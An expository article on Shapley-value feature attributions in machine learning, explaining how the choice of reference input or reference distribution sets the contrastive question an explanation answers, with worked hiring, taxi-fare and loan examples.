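# Choosing contrastive questions and reference distributions in feature-attribution explanations

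## Feature attribution, the Shapley value and absent features

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each feature, or input variable, a number called its attribution, which represents its share of the result. For example, a bank's model might estimate an applicant's risk of default from income, debts and payment history. A positive attribution for debts then means that the debts raised the estimate. Part of the demand for such explanations comes from law. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, mention the "right to explanation" in the European Union's data protection regulation and the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit.

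The attributions for a prediction add up to the difference between that prediction and another, which is either the prediction for one other input or an average over many. An input used for this comparison is a reference input (many authors say "baseline"), and a probability distribution that supplies reference inputs is a reference distribution. The choice of reference determines the contrastive question being answered, which has the form "why this outcome rather than that one?". For example, a rejected applicant's attributions can differ depending on whether the comparison is with accepted applicants or with all applicants.

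### Why attributions add up to a difference

The comparison is easy to overlook in simple models. A linear model multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a fixed weight $\beta_i$ and adds the products to a constant. The product $\beta_i x_i$, which looks like the obvious attribution for feature $i$, is the change in the output when the feature moves from zero to its actual value, and zero may not be a meaningful reference value. Chen and colleagues show this with a model whose features are height, weight and gender. They write the model in two equivalent ways, coding men as 0 in one and as 1 in the other, so the predictions are identical. With an input of all zeros as the reference, however, the same man's gender receives an attribution of 0 under the first coding and −10 under the second. The first coding compares him with a man and the second with a woman, and in both cases the reference person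 has no height and no weight.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, define additive feature attributions in a form that brings the comparison into the open. For a model $f$ with $M$ features and an input $x$,

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i .$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$ and $\phi_0$ is the reference prediction. Subtracting $\phi_0$ from both sides shows that the attributions sum to $f(x) - \phi_0$, a difference between two predictions. A model that ignores its inputs and always returns 0.3 shows why $\phi_0$ is needed. No feature contributes to that prediction, so $\phi_0$ must be 0.3. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) treats this summing condition as part of the framing of the problem, where the task is to divide the entire difference among the features.

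### Coalitions, payoffs and the Shapley value

In a linear model, each feature's effect doesn't depend on the values of the others, so dividing the effect among features is straightforward once the reference is chosen. In most models in use, features interact. A high income may matter a great deal for an applicant with large debts and hardly at all for one without, and it is then not obvious how to divide the joint effect between income and debt.

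Game theorists had faced this problem long before. In a cooperative game, a coalition $S$ is any subset of the players, and its payoff $v(S)$ is what it achieves by itself. The empty coalition has payoff $v(\emptyset) = 0$. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the payoff of the full coalition among its members.

Molnar (2023), in *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP*, explains the rule with a shared taxi. Alice alone would pay 15 dollars. Bob alone would pay 25, because he insists on a luxury car, and Charlie alone would pay 38, because he lives further away. Alice and Bob live together, so the two of them also pay 25. Alice and Charlie would pay 41, Bob and Charlie 51, and all three together 51. What Alice adds to the fare, her marginal contribution, depends on who is already in the car: 15 dollars if it is empty, nothing if Bob is there, 3 dollars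 if only Charlie is there, and nothing if both are. The three can get in in six different orders. Alice is first in two of them, second after Bob in one, second after Charlie in one, and last in two. Her Shapley value is her average over the six orders:

$$\tfrac{1}{6}(2 \cdot 15 + 1 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 0) = 5.50 .$$

The same calculation gives Bob 15.50 and Charlie 30, and the three amounts add up to the fare of 51 dollars.

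For a set $N$ of $M$ players, the general formula is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket holds the marginal contribution of player $i$ to the coalition $S$, and the sum runs over every coalition that lacks $i$. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order, because there are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the players before $i$, $(M-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after, and $M!$ orders in all. Shapley (1967) described the result in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

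The choice of weights affects whether the shares add up to the fare. If every coalition gets equal weight, the average marginal contribution is 4.50 dollars for Alice, 14.50 for Bob and 29 for Charlie. These total 48 dollars, which is 3 dollars less than the fare.

### The four axioms

Shapley derived the formula from conditions that a fair division should meet. Textbooks now usually list four:

- **Dummy:** a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
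- **Symmetry:** two players who would add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them receive equal shares.
- **Efficiency:** the shares sum to the payoff of the full coalition.
- **Linearity:** if one payoff is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share in it is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in those two.

(The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry lists three, because Shapley's original efficiency axiom also covers players who add nothing.)

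Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. Sarpong and Commey sketch the short proof. In a game whose value is 1 if the coalition includes every member of some group $T$ and 0 otherwise, players outside $T$ add nothing, so the dummy axiom gives them zero. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them $1/|T|$. Any game is a weighted sum of games of this kind, so linearity determines the shares uniquely.

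The result depends on imposing all four axioms together. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives an example of a rule that meets every axiom except linearity, in which dummy players receive nothing and all the others split the total equally. Under that rule, Alice would pay 17 dollars for a ride that would cost her 15 dollars alone. The result therefore depends heavily on linearity, the most technical-looking of the four axioms.

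### What it means for a feature to be absent

To use the Shapley value for explanation, one treats the features as players and builds the payoff from the model's output. Efficiency guarantees the summing condition for additive attributions if the payoff of the full coalition equals $f(x) - \phi_0$. This does not determine the payoffs of the smaller coalitions. The taxi analogy fails here because a ride without Charlie is a real event with a price, whereas a model with three inputs usually has no output for only two of them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, note that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values.

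A present feature keeps its value from the input being explained, but for an absent feature, someone must choose what to give the model instead. One early method avoids this choice by training a separate model on every subset of the features. This takes $2^M$ models for $M$ features, and the resulting attributions describe all of them, not only the model in use. Other methods insert a fixed value or average the output over many possible values. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found 26 explanation methods that simulate feature removal in ways like these. They separate the choice of how to remove features from the choice of how to summarise each feature's influence. The Shapley value is one way to summarise that influence, and it can be used with any removal method.

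The uniqueness theorem therefore applies only once someone has defined a payoff, and it does not establish whether that definition is a good one. In Lundberg and Lee's version, the attribution is likewise unique only for a given mapping from lists of present features to model inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi distinguish the model $f$ from the payoff $v$. The axioms govern how $v is divided among the features, but people read an attribution to learn about $f$. If the payoff also reflects correlations among the features in some population, a feature that the model never uses can still change $v$. That feature is then not a dummy in the game and may receive a substantial attribution.

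Once a payoff is chosen, the uniqueness theorem fixes how it is divided among the features, so Sundararajan and Najmi go a little too far when they conclude that the multiplicity of payoffs makes the result meaningless. But the axioms cannot justify the choice of payoff, which Sarpong and Commey judge to be often the most consequential modelling choice in this kind of attribution. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) likewise treats the different ways of representing absent features as non-interchangeable, because each makes its own assumptions about the data and the purpose of the explanation.

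Most people learn about these ideas through SHAP, short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations". Lundberg and Lee introduced the name in 2017, seven years after Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko first proposed using Shapley values to explain the predictions of arbitrary models. SHAP is now a family of methods, and a widely used Python library, `shap`, that compute or approximate the formula above. The methods do not all fill in absent features the same way, so two SHAP results for the same prediction can differ even when both are calculated correctly.

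The simplest way to fill the gaps is to take every absent value from one reference input $r$. The result is a composite input, which Merrick and Taly write as $z(x, r, S)$: it agrees with $x$ on the features in the coalition $S$ and with $r$ on all the others. With an empty coalition the composite input is $r$ itself, and with the full coalition it is $x$. The payoff is then

$$v(S) = f(z(x, r, S)) - f(r).$$

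Subtracting $f(r)$ makes the payoff of the empty coalition zero, as the theory requires. The full coalition's payoff is $f(x) - f(r)$, so the attributions sum to the difference between the two predictions. Merrick and Taly call this a single-reference game.

### A hiring model with two features

In a small example from Merrick and Taly, a moving company scores job applicants from 0 ("no hire") to 1 ("hire") using two yes/no features, whether the applicant is male and whether the applicant is a good lifter. The input (1,0), for instance, is a man who does not lift well. One model hires all men, and the other hires only men who lift well.

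| Male | Good lifter | Probability | Score if the model hires all men | Score if the model hires only men who lift well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

In this example, the model that hires only men who lift well has recommended (1,1), a man who lifts well. The reference input is (0,0), a woman who does not. The contrastive question is why he scored 1 when she scored 0. Each of the four coalitions has its own composite input.

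| Features present | Composite input | Score | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| Male | (1,0) | 0 | 0 |
| Good lifter | (0,1) | 0 | 0 |
| Both | (1,1) | 1 | 1 |

With two players the formula gives each marginal contribution a weight of one half. "Male" adds nothing to the empty coalition and adds 1 to the coalition that already contains "good lifter":

$$\phi_{\text{male}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 0.5 .$$

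The calculation for "good lifter" is the same with the two features swapped, and also gives 0.5. The two attributions sum to 1, the full difference between the scores. These values also follow directly from the axioms, since this is one of the all-or-nothing games in the uniqueness proof, with both features in the group $T$. For the model that hires all men, the same comparison gives 1 to "male" and 0 to "good lifter".

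An even split is a reasonable way to share credit between two features that achieve nothing separately, but it conceals how they work together. Suppose a third model awards half a point for being male and half a point for lifting well. For (1,1) against (0,0) it also yields 0.5 and 0.5, although it would give a man who cannot lift a score of 0.5 where the stricter model gives him 0. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* generalizes this objection. Whenever the payoff is zero for every coalition but the full one, each of the $d$ features receives $1/d$ of the total regardless of its value. The paper concludes that Shapley values tell a reader little about models whose features interact. The objection is sound as far as it goes, because the pair (0.5, 0.5) divides the gap between two particular applicants and does not show how the model would score a third.

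The calculation also used the model's score for (0,1), a woman who lifts well, although such applicants have probability zero in the table. This does no harm when the model is a hand-written rule. But if the model had been trained on past applicants, its training data would have included no one like her. Its score for her could then be close to arbitrary, yet it would have the same weight in the attributions as any other score.

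Apart from that, the probabilities have had no effect. The split against the reference input (0,0) would be the same if nine applicants in ten were women. The make-up of the applicant pool matters once the reference inputs come from it.

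## How a reference distribution splits into one-to-one comparisons

A single-reference game compares the explained input $x$ with one reference input $r$. Often the comparison of interest is with a group, such as all applicants or all those whom the model accepted. Merrick and Taly cover both cases with one payoff. They draw a reference input $R$ at random from a reference distribution $D$, form the composite input, and average the model's output over the draws:

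$$v_D(S) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\bigl[f(z(x, R, S))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\bigl[f(R)\bigr].$$

The second term is the mean prediction for the reference inputs. The formula gives the marginal payoff, which SHAP software calls interventional. The draw of $R$ does not depend on which features are present or what values they have in $x$. If $D$ puts all its probability on one input $r$, the formula reduces to the single-reference payoff $f(z(x, r, S)) - f(r)$, written $v_r(S)$ from here on. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) likewise treats a single baseline as a degenerate distribution.

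### Proposition 1

The formula leaves it unclear what sort of comparison with a group this is. It might, for instance, be a comparison with the group's typical member. Proposition 1 of Merrick and Taly settles the matter: the attribution against a distribution is the average of the attributions against its members, weighted by their probabilities. For every feature $i$,

$$\phi_i(v_D) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\bigl[\phi_i(v_R)\bigr].$$

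The proof is short. Both expectations in $v_D(S)$ run over the same $R$, so they combine into one:

$$v_D(S) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\bigl[f(z(x, R, S)) - f(R)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\bigl[v_R(S)\bigr].$$

The averaged game is therefore a weighted sum of single-reference games, where the weights are the probabilities under $D$ and are the same for every coalition. By the linearity axiom, each feature's attribution is the same weighted sum of its single-reference attributions, as the proposition states. The axiom covers only finite sums, and a continuous distribution involves infinitely many games, but the result still follows from the Shapley formula. The formula is a finite sum of payoffs with fixed weights, so taking the expectation before or after the sum gives the same attribution, as long as the expected outputs are finite.

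Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, proved a parallel theorem. They average over the orders in which features can join, then swap that average with the one over reference inputs. For a finite set of reference inputs, the average of single-reference values equals the true SHAP values, as they state in a later version, *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021). In 2019 they wrote only that the average "approaches" those values. The 2019 proof starts from conditional expectations but replaces them with interventional ones in its second step, so it establishes the result only for the marginal payoff.

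The theorem corrected the original version of DeepSHAP, a method for explaining neural networks, which used a single reference input equal to the average of all inputs. For a linear model, this gives the same result as averaging the attributions over the reference inputs. The attribution of feature $i$ against $r$ is $\beta_i(x_i - r_i)$, and averaging it just replaces $r_i$ with its mean. For other models the results generally differ, and the average input may be impossible, such as an applicant who is 0.9 male in the hiring example.

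Software can also use linearity to save time. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) presents an algorithm for models built from decision trees. Many reference inputs pass and fail the same tests on the way to a given leaf of a tree. Because of linearity, the algorithm can count how many inputs share each pattern and do the Shapley calculation once per pattern. On a network-intrusion dataset with 3.0 million rows to explain and 4.9 million reference rows, or nearly 15 trillion pairs, it computed all the attributions in 162 seconds on a CPU, compared with 44 minutes for the fastest earlier method.

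### The hiring example against all applicants

The model that hires only men who lift well gave a score of 1 to a man who lifts well, written as (1,1) with "male" first and "good lifter" second. When he was compared with (0,0), a woman who does not lift well, each feature received an attribution of 0.5.

When a man who lifts well is compared with (1,0), a man who does not, the attributions to "male" and "good lifter" are (0, 1). Both applicants are men, so taking "male" from either one gives the same composite input, and "good lifter" raises the score from 0 to 1 in either case. When he is compared with (0,1), a woman who lifts well, the attributions are (1, 0) because the two applicants differ only in "male". When he is compared with another man who lifts well, both attributions are zero because the inputs are identical. The average over all applicants weights each comparison's attributions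 by the probability of that reference applicant.

| Reference input | Probability | Attributions (male, lifter) | Probability × attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.05, 0.05) |
| (0,1) | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1,0) | 0.4 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.40) |
| (1,1) | 0.5 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| **Total** | 1 | | **(0.05, 0.45)** |

The averaged payoff gives the same answer. With only "male" present, the composite input scores 1 when the reference applicant lifts well, which happens with probability 0.5. Subtracting the mean reference prediction of 0.5 leaves a payoff of 0. With only "good lifter" present, it scores 1 when the reference applicant is a man, which happens with probability 0.9, so the payoff is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The full coalition has a payoff of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. "Male" therefore receives ½(0) + ½(0.5 − 0.4) = 0.05, and "good lifter" receives ½(0.4) + ½(0.5 − 0) =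 0.45.

The model treats its two features alike and the applicant has the value 1 for both, yet "good lifter" receives nine times as much attribution as "male". Merrick and Taly trace this to the distribution of the inputs, and the table shows how. The attributions against (1,0) and (0,1) mirror each other, but 40% of applicants are men who do not lift well and none are women who lift well. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that averaging preserves the symmetry between features only if the distribution is symmetric in them too. The uneven split is a sensible explanation of why this man scored higher than applicants in general, because nine in ten applicants are men and being a man seldom sets him apart.

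The decomposition works for groups as well as individuals. Half of the applicants, those at (0,0) and (1,0), score 0. Within that half their shares are 0.2 and 0.8, so the attributions against rejected applicants alone are

$$0.2 \times (0.5, 0.5) + 0.8 \times (0, 1) = (0.1, 0.9).$$

The accepted half contributes (0, 0), and averaging the two halves gives (0.05, 0.45) again. Comparing a hired man with all applicants halves the attributions he would get against only the applicants the model rejected, because half of the comparisons are with applicants just like him.

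A feature on which $x$ and $r$ agree always receives zero in that comparison, since switching it leaves the composite input unchanged. Chen and colleagues (2021) explained a model's prediction of fifteen-year mortality for a 74-year-old man. With the general population as the reference, age and sex received much of the attribution. With older men as the reference, sex received none, age received less, and physical activity received much more, because older people are less active than the general population.

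An image classifier showed a similar effect. With an all-black image as the only reference, the dark parts of a picture received little attribution, even where they seemed to matter. Averaging over 1,000 random training images instead gave dark pixels a larger share.

### What the attributions add up to

In each single-reference game the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(r)$. Averaging over the reference inputs gives the sum rule for a distribution:

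$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i(v_D) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\bigl[f(x) - f(R)\bigr] = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\bigl[f(R)\bigr].$$

The attributions sum to the prediction minus the mean reference prediction, and this mean takes the place of $\phi_0$ in the additive form. In the hiring example, 0.05 + 0.45 = 1 − 0.5.

The mean reference prediction determines the total attribution but not each feature's share. Suppose half of the reference applicants are (1,1) and the other half are (1,0). The mean prediction is still 0.5, but the attributions are (0, 0.5). If the other half are (0,1) instead, the attributions become (0.5, 0), and if they are (0,0), they become (0.25, 0.25). An explanation that reports only the mean reference prediction therefore omits information the reader needs about the reference applicants.

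Attributions depend on which feature values occur together, not only on how common each value is, because each comparison is with a whole applicant. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example that fits the same hiring rule. Half of the reference inputs are (0,0) and half are (1,1), which gives attributions of (0.25, 0.25). Drawing each feature separately, with the same probabilities, makes all four combinations equally likely. The mean prediction then falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the attributions rise to (0.375, 0.375).

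The reference distribution is thus part of the estimand, the quantity the calculation is meant to estimate. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) applies this point to the common practice of shrinking a large reference set. Using a random sample of the training data still estimates the attributions against the full training data. Replacing the data with a few k-means cluster centres changes the target to the attributions against those centres, which may be different.

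### Features that the model ignores

If changing a feature alone never changes a model's output, whatever values the other features have, that feature receives an attribution of zero under every reference distribution (Merrick and Taly, Proposition 2).

To prove it, take any reference input $r$ and any coalition $S$ that lacks the ignored feature $i$. The composite inputs $z(x, r, S \cup \{i\})$ and $z(x, r, S)$ agree on every feature except possibly $i$, so the model gives both the same output. The marginal contribution of $i$ is therefore

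$$v_r(S \cup \{i\}) - v_r(S) = f(z(x, r, S \cup \{i\})) - f(z(x, r, S)) = 0 .$$

This holds for every coalition, so $\phi_i(v_r) = 0$. By Proposition 1, the attribution against a distribution is an average of such values, so it is also zero.

For the model that hires all men, "good lifter" therefore receives zero attribution, and the attributions for (1,1) against the applicant pool are (0.1, 0). The converse of the proposition does not hold, because under the stricter model "male" received zero against (1,0) even though that model never hires a woman. A zero attribution may only mean that the explained input and the reference inputs have the same value for that feature.

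### Why the conditional payoff does not split this way

The conditional payoff averages the model's output over the cases that match $x$ on the present features, so the pool of cases depends on the coalition. Sundararajan and Najmi show that adding a feature never enlarges the pool. In the hiring example, the empty coalition averages over all applicants, and (1,0) has a weight of 0.4. If "male" is present, only the men remain, and (1,0) and (1,1) have weights of 4/9 and 5/9. If "good lifter" is present, only (1,1) remains, because no woman in the table lifts well, and the weight of (1,0) is 0. The proof of Proposition 1 does not apply here because it requires the same weights for all coalitions.

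Sometimes no reference distribution reproduces the conditional attributions. For the model that hires all men, the conditional payoff gives the input (1,1) attributions of (0.05, 0.05). Learning that an applicant lifts well raises the expected score from 0.9 to 1, because every good lifter in the pool is a man, and "good lifter" receives credit for this. By Proposition 2, it would receive zero under any reference distribution. Whether such credit is a mistake or useful information about the data is disputed. The attributions total 0.1 with either payoff, so the sum rule does not distinguish between the two.

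The conditional and marginal payoffs are equal when the features are independent, because the present features carry no information about the absent ones. Restricting the pool therefore does not change the distribution of the absent values.

The two payoffs can also differ greatly in computing time. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, studied decision trees with a finite dataset as the distribution. Single-reference and marginal attributions take polynomial time, so their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Computing conditional attributions is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P equals NP. Proposition 1 shows that one can compute marginal attributions by repeating the single-reference calculation for each row of the dataset and averaging the results, which keeps the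 running time polynomial. For many neural networks, however, even the single-reference calculation is intractable.

### Real reference inputs, impossible composites

Even when every reference input is a real case, the calculation also runs the model on composite inputs, which may be combinations that never occur, like the woman who lifts well, (0,1), in the hiring example. A model that hires every good lifter, man or woman, gives every applicant in the pool the same score as the model that hires only men who lift well. The two models differ only on (0,1), but the attributions for (1,1) are (0.05, 0.45) for the model that hires only men and (0, 0.5) for the other. If the models learned from past applicants, the 0.05 for "male" therefore depends on a score that no data supported.

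The composites can even be logically impossible. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* considers a model whose third feature is the product of the first two. Combining the input (2, 3, 6) with the reference input (1, 4, 4) can produce (2, 3, 4), whose third feature would have to be 6.

*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) shows that such composites can change which feature ranks first. The paper explains a loan model's rejection of a 35-year-old applicant. The model's features include age and life stage, and in the data each age belongs to exactly one life stage. One of the reference applicants is 63, with the life stage "older", so the composites include a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". When these mismatched composites are allowed, life stage has the largest attribution, about 0.23. Requiring age and life stage to match reduces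 that attribution to zero, and age then ranks first. The paper computes both results exactly, over all coalitions and reference inputs, so the difference is not due to sampling error.

Excluding impossible composites also has a drawback. In Lee and colleagues' proposed method, fixing the age also fixes the life stage. Age can therefore receive credit even when the model uses only life stage, so Proposition 2 no longer holds.

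## From a contrastive question to a reference distribution

Proposition 1 holds for any reference distribution, so it does not determine which one to use. The choice depends on what the person asking wants to know. Philosophers and psychologists have studied contrastive questions, and their work helps to explain how a question determines the cases for comparison.

### Fact and foil

In a contrastive question, the fact is what happened and the foil is the outcome or case named after "rather than". The philosopher Peter Lipton starts *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) from the view that explaining an event means giving its cause. We can know a cause without knowing what caused it, so a lender can cite an applicant's debts to explain a decision without knowing how the debts arose.

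But an event has many causes, and people seldom want to hear all of them. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton borrows an example from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Asked what caused a famine in India, a peasant cites the drought, while a World Health Organization official cites the government's failure to stock food. The two answers are compatible because the drought explains why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why it happened in India rather than in other countries.

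Lipton proposes that an explanation of "why this rather than that" must cite a cause of "this" (the fact) that has no counterpart in the case of "that" (the foil). Suppose Smith has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. If Smith had untreated syphilis and Jones did not, the syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis. It would not explain the contrast if Jones had it too, although it would still be a cause of Smith's paresis.

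The single-reference game has the same structure, since a feature with the same value in both inputs receives an attribution of zero. Lipton leaves open what to do when fact and foil differ in several ways, especially if some differences have opposing effects. The Shapley value is one possible rule for such cases. But Lipton is writing about causes in the world, whereas an attribution describes what changes a model's output, so a feature can raise the predicted risk of default without causing anyone to default.

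The fact and the foil can both be true. Smith and Jones could both have fallen ill, and a bank can reject two applicants in a row. Lipton suggests that we often ask about Jones because we want to know what would have been different about Smith if Smith had stayed well. Nobody can observe that, so we use a similar person who did stay well as a substitute. The same reasoning favours reference inputs that resemble the case being explained, and it has led some researchers to tailor the references to each person.

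### Questions that leave the foil out

People often ask "why?" without naming a foil. Kahneman and Miller (1986) argue in *Norm Theory* that such a question still implies one. "Why was John angry?" suggests that it would have been normal for John not to be angry, and the answer should explain the contrast between what happened and that alternative. In their account, people mostly construct the alternative after the event, from similar memories and imagined variations, rather than recall an expectation they already held.

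An experiment by Miller shows how much an answer can depend on an unstated foil. Miller asked student nurses and graduate nurses why they had gone into nursing. The students more often mentioned features of the profession, such as the respect it enjoys, and the graduates their own qualities, such as liking people. The difference vanished when Miller specified the comparison. Most people in both groups talked about nursing when asked why they chose it "rather than some other profession", and they talked mainly about themselves when asked why they chose it although most of their friends had not. The two groups had apparently been answering different questions, not expressing different beliefs about causes.

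An attribution without a stated reference can cause the same confusion. The software always compares against some reference, and a reader who does not know which one may assume a different one.

Some foils are also more sensible than others. A student who failed a test would have avoided the F if a lion had eaten the teacher, or if she had drunk less the night before, but only the second possibility is worth her attention. In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argue that people judge the relevance of such alternatives by norms, which include what is usual and what is right.

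These two kinds of norm can conflict. *Cause and Norm* describes an experiment in which participants read about a receptionist who runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one. The department lets assistants take pens and tells professors to buy their own, but in practice both groups take them. Participants agreed that the professor had caused the problem, with an average rating of 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, and disagreed that the assistant had. Professors took pens regularly, so the rule must have mattered as well as the frequency.

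A reference distribution copied from past data represents only what is usual. Someone who suspects that a lender has broken its own rules may instead need a comparison with applicants who were entitled to the same treatment, even if those applicants make up a small part of the data.

### Formulate, approximate, explain

Merrick and Taly turn these ideas into a three-step procedure. In the first step, *formulate*, someone asks a contrastive question that specifies the relevant reference inputs. Merrick and Taly want the person who receives the explanation to make this choice consciously, whereas other methods treat it as a technical detail.

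Their example is grading software that gives a student's essay a B+. They recommend comparing it with the essays that received an A−, the next grade up, rather than with every essay submitted. The full pool includes much weaker essays, and comparisons with those would mainly show what the student did well. Attributions computed against the A− essays show what kept the grade down.

A question of this sort determines a reference distribution by restricting a population. If $P$ is the distribution of cases in the population and $F$ is the set of cases that fit the foil, then

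$$D(r) = \begin{cases} P(r)/P(F) & \text{if } r \in F, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Dividing by $P(F)$ makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 and leaves their proportions unchanged.

The second step, *approximate*, is to draw reference inputs $r_1, \dots, r_N$ from $D$ and calculate the Shapley values of each single-reference game, exactly if possible and otherwise by sampling. The third step, *explain*, is to summarise the attributions, usually by their mean, which estimates the attribution against $D$, though one can also show a few representative comparisons. Merrick and Taly advise reporting the uncertainty that sampling adds and checking how widely the individual attributions vary before relying on the mean.

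### Three questions about one hiring decision

In the hiring example, the first step changes the answer. The model hires only men who lift well, and it has hired one such man. The applicants it rejected are women who do not lift well, (0,0), and men who do not lift well, (1,0).

| Why did the model hire him rather than … | Weight of (0,0) | Weight of (1,0) | Attributions (male, lifter) |
|---|---|---|---|
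| the rejected applicants? | 0.2 | 0.8 | (0.1, 0.9) |
| the rejected men? | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| the rejected women? | 1 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The attributions sum to 1 in every row, and only the split changes.

The model never hires a woman, but even comparing the hired man with the rejected women gives "male" only half of the total, because those women also differ from him in lifting. No woman in the pool lifts well, so no reweighting of the actual applicants can give "male" more than 0.5.

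A question in ordinary language also leaves some details open. "The rejected applicants" might mean this year's or the past decade's, and it might mean those the model rejected or those a manager turned down afterwards. The question also leaves open how to weight applicants within the group. The table weights each type of applicant by how common it is, but weighting the two types equally would change the first answer from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.25, 0.75).

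### Other cases, other outputs and other times

The foil in each of these questions is a different case, with its own features and prediction. But "rather than" can also introduce a different output for the same case, or the same case at a different time, and these require different calculations.

"Why did this essay get a B+ rather than an A−?" is ambiguous in this way. It may ask for a comparison with other essays that earned an A−, or it may ask why the software preferred one grade to the other for this essay. If the software calculates a score for every possible grade, the second reading changes the function to explain. The new function is the difference between two scores:

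$$g(x) = f_{\text{B+}}(x) - f_{\text{A−}}(x).$$

By linearity, each feature's attribution for $g$ is its attribution for the B+ score minus its attribution for the A− score, provided both use the same reference distribution. If good spelling adds 0.2 to each score, its attribution for $g$ is zero because it does not favour a B+ over an A−, though it may matter a great deal to the grade in general.

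After choosing this question, we must still choose the distribution of the reference input $R$, because the attributions for $g$ sum to $g(x) - \mathbb{E}[g(R)]$. If a model outputs only one number, such as a risk of default, it has no second score to subtract. Answering "Why 0.28 rather than 0.10?" then requires a reference input with a score of 0.10, and many very different applicants may have that score.

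When the foil is the same case at another time, the reference input is an earlier or later record. Kahneman and Miller discuss another of Hart and Honoré's examples, in which a man with a stomach ulcer gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife wants to know why he is ill today and not on other days, so she blames the parsnips. His doctor wants to know why he is ill when other people are not, and blames the ulcer.

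Shapley values reproduce both answers for the same model and input when only the reference changes. Suppose a model outputs 1, predicting indigestion, only for someone who has an ulcer and eats parsnips. The wife compares her husband with himself on days when he doesn't eat parsnips. He has the ulcer in both cases, so the ulcer receives 0 and the parsnips receive 1. If the doctor compares him with people who ate the same meal but have no ulcer, the ulcer receives 1 and the parsnips receive 0.

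Merrick and Taly found a real pair of this kind in bicycle rental data. Their model predicted 210 rentals for 9 p.m. on a day in May 2012 and far fewer for 2 p.m. on a colder day. The humidity, the season and whether it was a working day were comparable, so the comparison is almost entirely about time of day and temperature.

Comparisons over time have a further complication if the model has changed in between. Suppose a bank accepted an applicant last year with the model $f_{\text{old}}$ and the record $r$, and rejects her this year with $f_{\text{new}}$ and the record $x$. One way to write the difference is

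$$f_{\text{new}}(x) - f_{\text{old}}(r) = \bigl[f_{\text{new}}(x) - f_{\text{new}}(r)\bigr] + \bigl[f_{\text{new}}(r) - f_{\text{old}}(r)\bigr].$$

The first bracket can be divided among her features. The second is the effect of replacing the model, and it would be there even if nothing about her had changed.

### A rejected loan application

Merrick and Taly tested the procedure on data from Lending Club, an American lender. Their model uses five features to predict whether a borrower will default. They chose a high-income applicant whose predicted risk was 0.28, above their assumed threshold for acceptance, and compared this person first with all applicants and then with accepted applicants only.

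| Feature | Attribution against all applicants | Share of total | Attribution against accepted applicants | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 77% | 0.11 | 50% |
| Address | 0.03 | 23% | 0.04 | 18% |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0% | 0.03 | 14% |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0% | 0.02 | 9% |
| Income | 0.00 | 0% | 0.02 | 9% |
| **Sum of rounded values** | 0.13 | | 0.22 | |

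Recently opened accounts come first in both comparisons. The debt-to-income ratio, credit score and income seem to play no part when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but they make up about a third of the total when the comparison is with accepted applicants. Merrick and Taly conclude that the comparison with all applicants would mislead someone into thinking these three features were unimportant to the rejection. The 95% confidence intervals extend less than 0.001 on either side of each value, so sampling error does not explain the change.

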